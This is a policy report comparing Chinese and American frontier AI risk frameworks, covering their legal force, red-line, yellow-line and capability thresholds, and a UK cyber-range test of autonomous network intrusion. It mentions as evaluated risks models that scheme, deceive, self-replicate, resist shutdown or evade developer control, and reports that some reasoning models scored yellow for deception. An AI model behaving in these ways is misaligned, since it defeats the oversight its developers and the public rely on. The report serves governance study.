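# Misuse, self-replication and loss of control in Chinese AI risk frameworks, compared with those of American labs

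## The documents compared, their authors and their legal standing

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how developers should look for the gravest dangers from the most advanced AI models, mostly by testing, and what they should do if they find them. The dangers include help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers have voluntarily published such frameworks since 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google owns).

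Chinese institutions have produced two series of frameworks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the latest in a yearly series from a national standards committee. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now at version 2.0, comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Both series include a version 2.0, published ten months apart, so they are called the TC260 framework and the Shanghai framework below. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is a companion to the Shanghai framework for models that anyone can download.

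The current texts in December 2026 are TC260 framework 3.0 (September 2026), Shanghai framework 2.0 (July 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Companies revise these policies often and sometimes quietly, and the entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Earlier versions still matter as evidence because much of the commentary on the Chinese documents concerns them, as do both reports in which Shanghai AI Lab tested models against its own framework.

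### Terms the frameworks share

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the best at the time. That standard changes, so lawmakers have looked for a fixed measure. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a set of exam questions on virology or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring how people use it.

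Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Breaking into a hospital's network is misuse if a criminal directs a model to do it, but a loss-of-control concern if the model does it without being told to, because it helps finish an ordinary task. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may help in the first case and do nothing in the second, where nobody made such a request.

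A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. People often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because most developers withhold the training data and training code. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

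The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". The title page of TC260 framework 3.0 translates it as "safety" in the document's name and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's. When version 1.0 appeared, Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) used "security", as did the law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. In the American frameworks, "security" mostly means protecting a model's weights from theft, and "safety" covers the rest. *Anquan* does not distinguish between the two, and TC260 framework 3.0 covers a correspondingly wide range of risks. These include invented facts in a model's output, biased training data, leaks of personal information, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and models that resist being switched off. Severe risk is therefore one part of the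 TC260 framework, whereas it is nearly the whole subject of the Shanghai framework and the American ones.

### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration of China

According to Xinhua, the Standardization Administration, China's national standards agency, formed TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity). TC260 takes its political direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes TC260 as an organisation under the CAC that formulates many of China's technical AI standards, and the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. In the preface to version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 states that it did the work under the CAC's guidance.

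Each version has appeared in September, at the national cybersecurity week. TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, officially to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that the Chinese government had issued in October 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the drafters gathered views from across the AI community. It describes the framework as closer to a "toolbox" than to hard law, and as groundwork for more detailed rules.

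Version 2.0 was released in Kunming on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025) reported for China Daily that the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, which also answers to the CAC, developed it with research institutes and companies. It kept the structure of the previous version. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main additions were a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them.

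TC260 released version 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies. In the preface, TC260 says that within a year models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says AI had also made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and harm that began on a network could now spread into the physical world. TC260 adds that AI has started to accelerate its own improvement and that, in the longer term, its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

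Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gave much the same account of the series in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said version 1.0 dealt mainly with flaws inside AI systems and risks in their use, 2.0 gave more attention to knock-on effects on employment and ethics, and 3.0 turned to agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The table of contents of 3.0 supports this account, since the longest of its three appendices is a risk-management scheme for agents.

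TC260 addresses a very broad readership, with separate guidelines for model developers, for those who build and deploy applications, for those who operate them, and for users. Another chapter sets out measures for government bodies, including regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which new products have some room for error). Only part of the document is addressed to companies that train frontier models.

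### Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and Z.AI

The two Chinese series have different authors, but Zhou Bowen connects them. He directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs TC260's working group for AI safety, which first met in March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which reported the appointment, lists vice-chairs from CNCERT, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from other state bodies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. His appointment gives the lab's ideas a route into national standards, but it does not make the Shanghai framework an official document.

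Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed nonprofit research institute. Concordia AI is a private organisation, which Tse and colleagues describe as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. The two published Shanghai framework 1.0 in July 2025, to coincide with the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. The conference has strong political support. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks that year, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

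Zhang, Kodama and colleagues see the document as a shift in the Chinese debate, from moderating what chatbots say to preventing catastrophes. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), they say it is meant as an example for developers of general-purpose models to adopt. The document sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards.

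Version 2.0 appeared in July 2026. Tse and colleagues describe a six-stage process: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result against the thresholds, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. The red lines in version 2.0 cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

Shanghai AI Lab has also tested actual models, which TC260 has not done. It published the first results in July 2025 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for which Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical evaluations. An enlarged edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice: A Risk Analysis Technical Report v1.5* (2026), followed in February 2026 with new and harder tests, including 17 additional cyberattack scenarios. The two are called the Shanghai test reports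 in later sections. Both came out before Shanghai framework 2.0 and use version 1.0, so their findings do not show how any model would perform against the current text.

The open-weight companion adapts Shanghai framework 2.0 for developers that publish their models' weights. Many of the framework's procedures assume that, after launch, the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a faulty version. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of these. Tse and colleagues go through the framework's six stages, mark where the procedures depend on such control, and propose substitutes. They cover only open-weight models near the frontier, so as not to burden the many smaller ones.

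Five of the contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and publishes the GLM series of models. Z.AI is the only commercial developer of frontier models that helped write the Chinese documents, and it has a direct interest in how strict the rules for open release become. The companion also mixes up versions of the TC260 framework. Its text attributes certain recommendations on open-source models to version 2.0, but the matching bibliography entry is for 3.0.

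### The American frameworks

An American framework is a company's statement of what it will do with its own models. Anthropic published the earliest of those compared here, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also promised in it to pause development if the safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic called version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite". It introduced a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports covering all the models Anthropic has deployed.

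Anthropic then clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April and revised the one for chemical and biological weapons in May, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, the fifth text in under five months, took effect on 8 July 2026. Descriptions of the policy written in 2025, including most of those in the Chinese literature, therefore refer to an earlier, different text.

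OpenAI has gone longer without a new edition of its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025 and concentrates on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In May 2026 the company also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document's contents list has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

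Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued the third version in September 2025. Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and now uses the title Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite its second version without a date.

### What legal force the documents have

The weight of an instruction depends on who wrote it and for whom. When Anthropic sets a capability threshold, it tells the public what it will do about its own models. A red line in the Shanghai framework commits nobody until a developer adopts it. TC260, a body close to the regulator, addresses its guidance to the whole Chinese AI sector, which makes the guidance general.

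| Document | Author | Current version | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | 3.0, September 2026 | Developers, deployers, operators and users of AI; government bodies | Guidance, not binding |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | 2.0, July 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | None; model text for voluntary adoption |
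| Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | Concordia AI and Z.AI (Tse and colleagues) | First edition, November 2026 | Developers and hosts of frontier open-weight models | None; model text for voluntary adoption |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic | Company policy |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | OpenAI | Company policy |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | May 2026 | OpenAI, with regulators as readers | Explains compliance with Californian and EU requirements |
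| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | Google | Company policy |
| Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Meta | 2, undated | Meta | Company policy |

Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that version 3.0 of TC260's framework is not compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, so firms have reason to measure themselves against it first. The Carnegie Endowment read version 2.0 as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. This reading has some support, since in January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft plan of the existing and future standards that would put version 1.0 into practice.

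Binding Chinese rules on AI, which Zhang and colleagues review, aim mostly at other harms. Under the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. The criteria include socialist values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. A national standard of April 2025, formally a recommendation, adds detail by listing 31 categories of risk, most of which concern content and users' rights. In October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article lists what the state will do, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. Chinese developers, unlike their American competitors, thus face a government check before launching a public chatbot,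 but none of these rules requires them to publish a plan for catastrophic risk.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below that point. The signatories included all four American companies compared here and Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI. The commitments have no enforcement mechanism, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had yet fulfilled them.

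Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed China's own industry commitments in December 2024 through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues quote the main pledges, which are to assess safety before releasing a model, to keep testing it throughout its life, and to set up procedures for dealing with vulnerabilities. The commitments require less than the Seoul ones, because signatories did not have to name thresholds or publish a framework. A revised version, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, added a pledge to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues tentatively read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies joined then, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

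Publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk was voluntary in the United States until California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires every large developer of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework must address risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

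The law largely lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but penalizes them for departing from the text they publish. This gives them a reason to keep the legal document separate from their more ambitious policy. Two companies have done so, OpenAI with its Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic with a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remain technically voluntary.

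New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty to publish and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws the same month, but Zhang and colleagues believe that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. The European Union's AI Act also applies to these companies. Its Code of Practice, from July 2025, calls for developers to write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding obligations.

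The company frameworks predate all of these laws, and GovAI credits them with serving as a foundation for the legislation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators also require evaluations for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain a framework. They argue that this duty would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency-response system. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on the subject. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

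## Risk thresholds: red lines, yellow lines, grades and capability levels

A risk threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards to a model, restrict access to it, delay its release or stop training it. Setting the threshold in advance matters because by the time a model is finished, the developer has spent a great deal of money on it, and the people who decide on its release have strong reasons to judge it safe enough.

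Older industries often state such limits as probabilities. A nuclear regulator can set a maximum yearly chance of damage to a reactor core, and an operator can use decades of data on pumps and valves to argue that a plant stays below it. AI catastrophes have no comparable record. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, adds that developers have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not emerged yet. AI frameworks therefore mostly replace the probability with something easier to establish.

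Some thresholds are defined by an outcome that must not happen, such as mass deaths from a weapon that an AI system helped to build. People with very different views of AI can agree on an outcome threshold, but it works poorly as a warning because the harm has already happened by the time the threshold is crossed.

Other thresholds name a capability, such as guiding a beginner through making a known pathogen. Developers can test for a capability before release, and must apply certain safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, treats capability thresholds as a standard component. However, a capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on whether anyone will use the model for harm and whether defenders will stop them.

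Grades are assigned to applications rather than models, so a homework helper and a control system for a dam could receive different grades even if they ran on the same model.

Measurement is difficult for all of the frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, judges company policies against this requirement. Much of the existing language does not meet it. Several frameworks rely on "uplift", the help a person gets from a model beyond what other tools would give. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right danger, but argues that nobody can enforce the phrase consistently because it has no number attached.

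### The AI-45° Law

The red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework come from a diagram in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Shanghai AI Lab co-written by Zhou Bowen. The "law" is a recommendation that AI capability and AI safety advance at the same rate, shown as a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line, but they judge that safety has fallen far behind capability, and they call the result "crippled AI".

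The red lines occupy the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues describe this as the region of irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. They take their examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had proposed red lines on autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line is an early warning that a system may be close to the red region. Models above it need more rigorous assurance than the basic testing required below it. Yang and colleagues meant the yellow line to complement existing policies such as Anthropic's, so the Chinese scheme was partly a response to the American ones from the start.

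Yang and colleagues offer the diagram as an illustration, and it is a clear enough guide to priorities. It has a basic problem as a measuring instrument, because an angle on a graph depends on the units of the axes. If *c* is capability and *s* is safety, the balanced line is *s* = *c*. Expressing safety in units half as large doubles every safety score, so the same balanced progress follows the line *s* = 2*c*, at about 63 degrees, even though the models haven't changed. Showing that a particular model lies below the line would require a common unit for capability and safety, and nobody has one.

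The paper is also somewhat unclear about what makes a model cross a line. A model's position on the graph depends on both axes, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could stay out of the red region. But in the text, Yang and colleagues describe the yellow line as a signal that a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, which would mean that capability alone determines whether a model crosses it. The framework that grew out of the paper has the same ambiguity.

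### How the Shanghai framework places a model in a zone

The procedure starts by identifying the kind of risk and the source of the threat. The web page for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four kinds of risk. Misuse comes from malicious people outside the system, and loss of control comes from the model's own tendency to undermine control. Accidents result from operators' errors or the model's misjudgments, and systemic risks result from a poor fit between the technology and the institutions around it.

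Assessors then work out how the harm could come about, using three dimensions that the Shanghai documents abbreviate as E-T-C. Tse and colleagues define them as follows:

- The **deployment environment** is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the rules that apply, the infrastructure it depends on and the oversight available.
- The **threat source** is whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, a misaligned model, a human mistake or an unforeseen interaction between systems.
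- The **enabling capability** is the ability that makes the harm possible when the model runs without additional safeguards. Assessors pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, whose presence or absence decides whether the harm can occur at all.

The three dimensions are meant to capture differences in risk that a test of the model's capabilities would not show. For example, a developer may have a model that can write working attack software but offer it only through a monitored service, to customers whose identity it has checked. The monitoring makes abuse easier to spot, and the identity checks keep out some of the likely attackers. If the developer drops the checks, the risk rises even though the model is the same.

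The assessors derive the lines from this analysis. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and Shanghai AI Lab's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, treated yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. A scenario specifies a combination of environment, source and capability, so it is much easier to test than an outcome. The term "early-warning indicator" fits the purpose of yellow lines but is less precise, because an indicator might be a whole scenario or a single test score.

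The last step is to sort the model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model routinely with continued monitoring. The yellow zone requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the red zone requires suspending development or deployment until the risk has come down. Tse and colleagues also label the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", terms long used in British industrial safety regulation. They judge whether a model is green by its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer can therefore move a model to a safer zone by improving its safeguards, even if its capabilities stay the same.

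A red line is an outcome, yet the documents describe models as crossing red lines. This is best read as meaning that a model crosses a line when it makes the outcome a realistic possibility. Someone must then decide how likely the outcome has to be for the line to count as crossed, which is the kind of probability judgment that red lines were supposed to replace.

#### What the first tests found

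The lab's first report covered eighteen models available by July 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research outside human control. Most were green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but several reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion and manipulation.

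For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion. A high score on a test of hazardous knowledge does not show that a real person could use the model's answers to make a weapon. The three-colour scheme has no category for "unknown", so the lab had to explain this uncertainty in words.

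It also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but assigned no zone. Collusion is a systemic risk, and the lab explained that it cannot be assessed from the relationship between a model's capability and risk alone. So the method does not extend easily to systemic risk, the framework's fourth category.

All of these models are far behind today's, so the verdicts are now useful mainly as a demonstration of the method and as a baseline. In the summer of 2025, the lab rated every model it tested green for cyberattacks.

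#### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework keeps the red and yellow lines and the three zones. Its red lines differ most clearly from the 2025 tests under version 1.0 in how they divide the risks. In 2025 the lab tested biological and chemical dangers as one area, and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as separate areas. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 sets separate red lines for biological and chemical risks. Loss of control is a single domain with its own red line, and several of the behaviours tested in 2025 could lead to it.

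The open-weight companion goes a step further with a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Tse and colleagues give public education about misinformation, better cyber defences and compulsory screening of DNA orders as examples. A model crosses a threshold, on their account, when environment, source and capability together outpace what society can absorb. One might write this as

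exposure(*E*, *T*, *C*) > *R*,

where *R* is resilience. This is only shorthand, because Tse and colleagues want a holistic judgment over all the dimensions and supply no formula or units.

Under this approach, the same model can be above the threshold in one country and below it in another, or drop below it after laboratories start screening orders. This is realistic, but it makes the threshold harder to use as a commitment. A developer under pressure to release could argue that resilience has improved, and outsiders would have little to check that claim against. Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open-weight models, since the developer gives up control over the model's environment and users.

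### The TC260 grades

In the principles at the front of framework 3.0, TC260 instead calls for grading risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then matching the response to the grade. The first appendix sets out the grading principles in only three pages of the Chinese text.

Grading by setting is a familiar way to regulate technology, since a wrong answer from a system that doses medicine may kill someone, while one from a museum guide is a nuisance. Scale matters because even a small error rate produces many errors when a hundred million people use a product. Level of intelligence is the dimension closest to what the American frameworks measure. It is presumably included because a system that plans and acts for itself can do more damage than one that only retrieves documents.

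Scale is the easiest of the three dimensions to measure, because a company can count users, transactions or connected machines. Settings have no natural unit, but a regulator can rank them and publish the list, as the European Union did with the high-risk uses in its AI Act. Level of intelligence is the hardest to measure, because scores on benchmarks (standard test sets) go out of date quickly, and a system may be excellent at programming but bad at noticing that a customer has changed her mind. In stating the principle, TC260 gives no figure for any of the three dimensions and no rule for combining them. Two careful assessors could therefore grade the same product differently, for example if one gave most weight to its modest number of users and the other to its access to a power station.

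Better tests would help, but they are not readily available for TC260 to adopt. Writing about version 2.0, the Carnegie Endowment noted that a growing number of Chinese organisations evaluate AI safety, but that the science of measurement is still relatively immature in China and elsewhere.

TC260's grades are vague, but their bigger limitation for catastrophic risk is that they depend on where a model is used and by whom. A new frontier model has no setting or users before release, so an assessor has little to grade while the developer could still hold it back. TC260's principles do call for timely measures against risks to human survival, and for work on consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. The call for guidelines suggests that the series still lacks agreed criteria for catastrophe.

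### High, Critical and the other American levels

The American companies define most of their thresholds by what a model can do, but they differ in how much harm they include in the definitions.

OpenAI has two levels for each area that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Under version 2, a model is High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce new ones without precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These general definitions then become specific ones. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

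- With tools but no human help, it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develops working exploits for them.
- It devises and carries out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High threshold is helping a novice create a known threat, and its Critical threshold is helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. For AI that improves AI, one way to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. This threshold is about as measurable as any in these documents. The cyber definition leaves much more to judgment because it uses words like "hardened" and "many".

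Anthropic has changed its wording most often. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set thresholds for two subjects. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the lower threshold was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher was substantial help to a state programme. For automated AI research, the first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and committed to studying them instead. Since the 2026 revisions, this wording still shows the type of threshold but no longer Anthropic's exact obligations.

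Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no mitigating measures. Its third framework has such levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, Google DeepMind has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much better they would do and what damage would follow. The company also runs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold that, much like a yellow line, is meant to be reached before the critical level.

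Meta's reasoning comes closest to the Shanghai approach. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, published in July 2025 and since replaced, started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the threat scenarios that could produce them, just as Shanghai AI Lab derives yellow-line scenarios from red-line outcomes. One of the outcomes was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-scale network protected by best practice. A model reached the critical threshold if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A model was high-risk if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario but would not enable it.

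These terms do not correspond exactly. OpenAI's High is closer to a yellow line than to a red one, because a company can still release a High model if the safeguards are good enough. Critical is more serious, but it also describes what a model can do, whereas a Shanghai red line describes what happens in the world. "Red line" also has a looser meaning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal to governments for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks, which does not use zones or test scores.

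### One test under every scheme

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. This one imitated a company's network. The institute had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

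The test was easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the test as a measure of capability, since the Shanghai method defines capability without additional safeguards. The other two conditions matter more, because a real security team might notice an intruder and shut it out.

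Only OpenAI's policy governs GPT-6.2 Astra. The table applies the other schemes as if they also governed it, and uses the 2025 texts for Anthropic and Meta.

| Scheme | Threshold | Crossed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Yellow line for cyber offence | Very probably | The model completed a whole attack on a hardened network unaided |
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Red line for cyber offence | Undecided | The test had no real victim, attacker or defender |
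| TC260 framework 3.0 | Risk grade | No grade possible | A grade needs an application with a setting and users |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Yes | Automated operation against a hardened target |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | New strategies against a hardened target |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | None for cyberattacks | No threshold to cross | Cyber operations were a subject for study |
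| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Critical capability level for cyber uplift | Undecided | Requires an estimate of expected harm |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Critical | Undecided | Turns on "uniquely enable", defences and mitigation |

OpenAI's High level is easy to apply here because the model automated an entire operation against a target that the testers had hardened, which is close to the wording of the definition. For Critical, the institute considers that its result supports the rating OpenAI has given both models. The evidence bears on the second of the two routes, new strategies carried out against hardened targets. It bears much less on the other, which concerns many real-world critical systems, because the test used one simulated company. A sceptic could still argue that a network without defenders is not fully hardened. That matters little here because OpenAI has accepted the higher rating,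 but it could matter a great deal for a company that wanted to avoid the label.

Under the Shanghai framework, the test is strong evidence about enabling capability but only partial evidence about the rest. The low cost is relevant to the threat source, because very few attackers would be unable to afford $168 a run. Lack of expertise would not stop many either, if the model needs no help. On this evidence, GPT-6.2 Astra has very probably crossed any useful yellow line for cyber offence. To judge whether it has crossed the red line, an assessor would need to know how the model fares against a defended network, how well OpenAI's safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them, and what the unacceptable outcome would require beyond breaking into one company. The test was not designed to establish any of this.

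TC260's Framework 3.0 describes the danger well but sets no threshold for an assessor to apply. It lists the spread of attack capability as a risk because a person can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and the British result is a good example. The result is weaker evidence for a neighbouring entry, which covers agents that start attacking on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. The models in the cyber range were told to break in, so the result shows their capability, while the entry concerns propensity. The result also suggests a high level of intelligence, but the grade depends on the public affected and the scale of use as well, and a simulated network has neither. An assessor could grade a security product that a company built on GPT-6.2 Astra.

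Whether the model reaches Google DeepMind's level is undecided because there is no estimate of the harm it would cause. Two people could accept every detail of the test and still disagree about the level, because one expects criminals to get hold of the unprotected model and the other expects the safeguards to hold or defenders to use the same tools first.

Meta's outcome, an automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, is the closest match in substance, but the word "uniquely" makes it hard to apply. GPT-6 Astra passed the same test, so GPT-6.2 Astra was not the only model that could do it. If "uniquely" means compared with everything else available, the first model to gain a dangerous ability crosses the line and later ones may not, even if they are cheaper or easier to obtain. If it means compared with tools other than frontier AI, both models may have crossed the line,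 although the test had no defenders and the answer also depends on whether the developer can mitigate the risk.

Test results from 2025 and 2026 give some indication of how much warning a yellow line can provide. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found no model over its yellow line for cyber offence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the British institute's small, weakly defended network, and the institute's hardest network had been beaten by the start of December. Shanghai AI Lab and the British institute used different tests and models, so their results do not form a single trend. Still, an early-warning line set around the April result would have left a developer less than eight months to prepare stronger safeguards before a model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did.

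## Misuse: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation

Every framework covers people who use AI to do harm, but the frameworks differ on how bad the intention or the harm has to be. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) attributes AI risks to technical flaws and to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use", and the Chinese text of version 3.0 uses the same three terms. The mildest, *wuyong* (误用), means using something wrongly and implies no bad intention. Version 1.0 therefore lists office workers who paste internal documents into a chatbot as well as hackers who use one to write malicious code.

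Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 is much narrower. It sets misuse thresholds only for areas where misuse could cause severe harm, and each threshold is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Shanghai AI Lab also selected risks by severity for its July 2025 test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, choosing those that could escalate quickly and threaten public health, national security or social stability.

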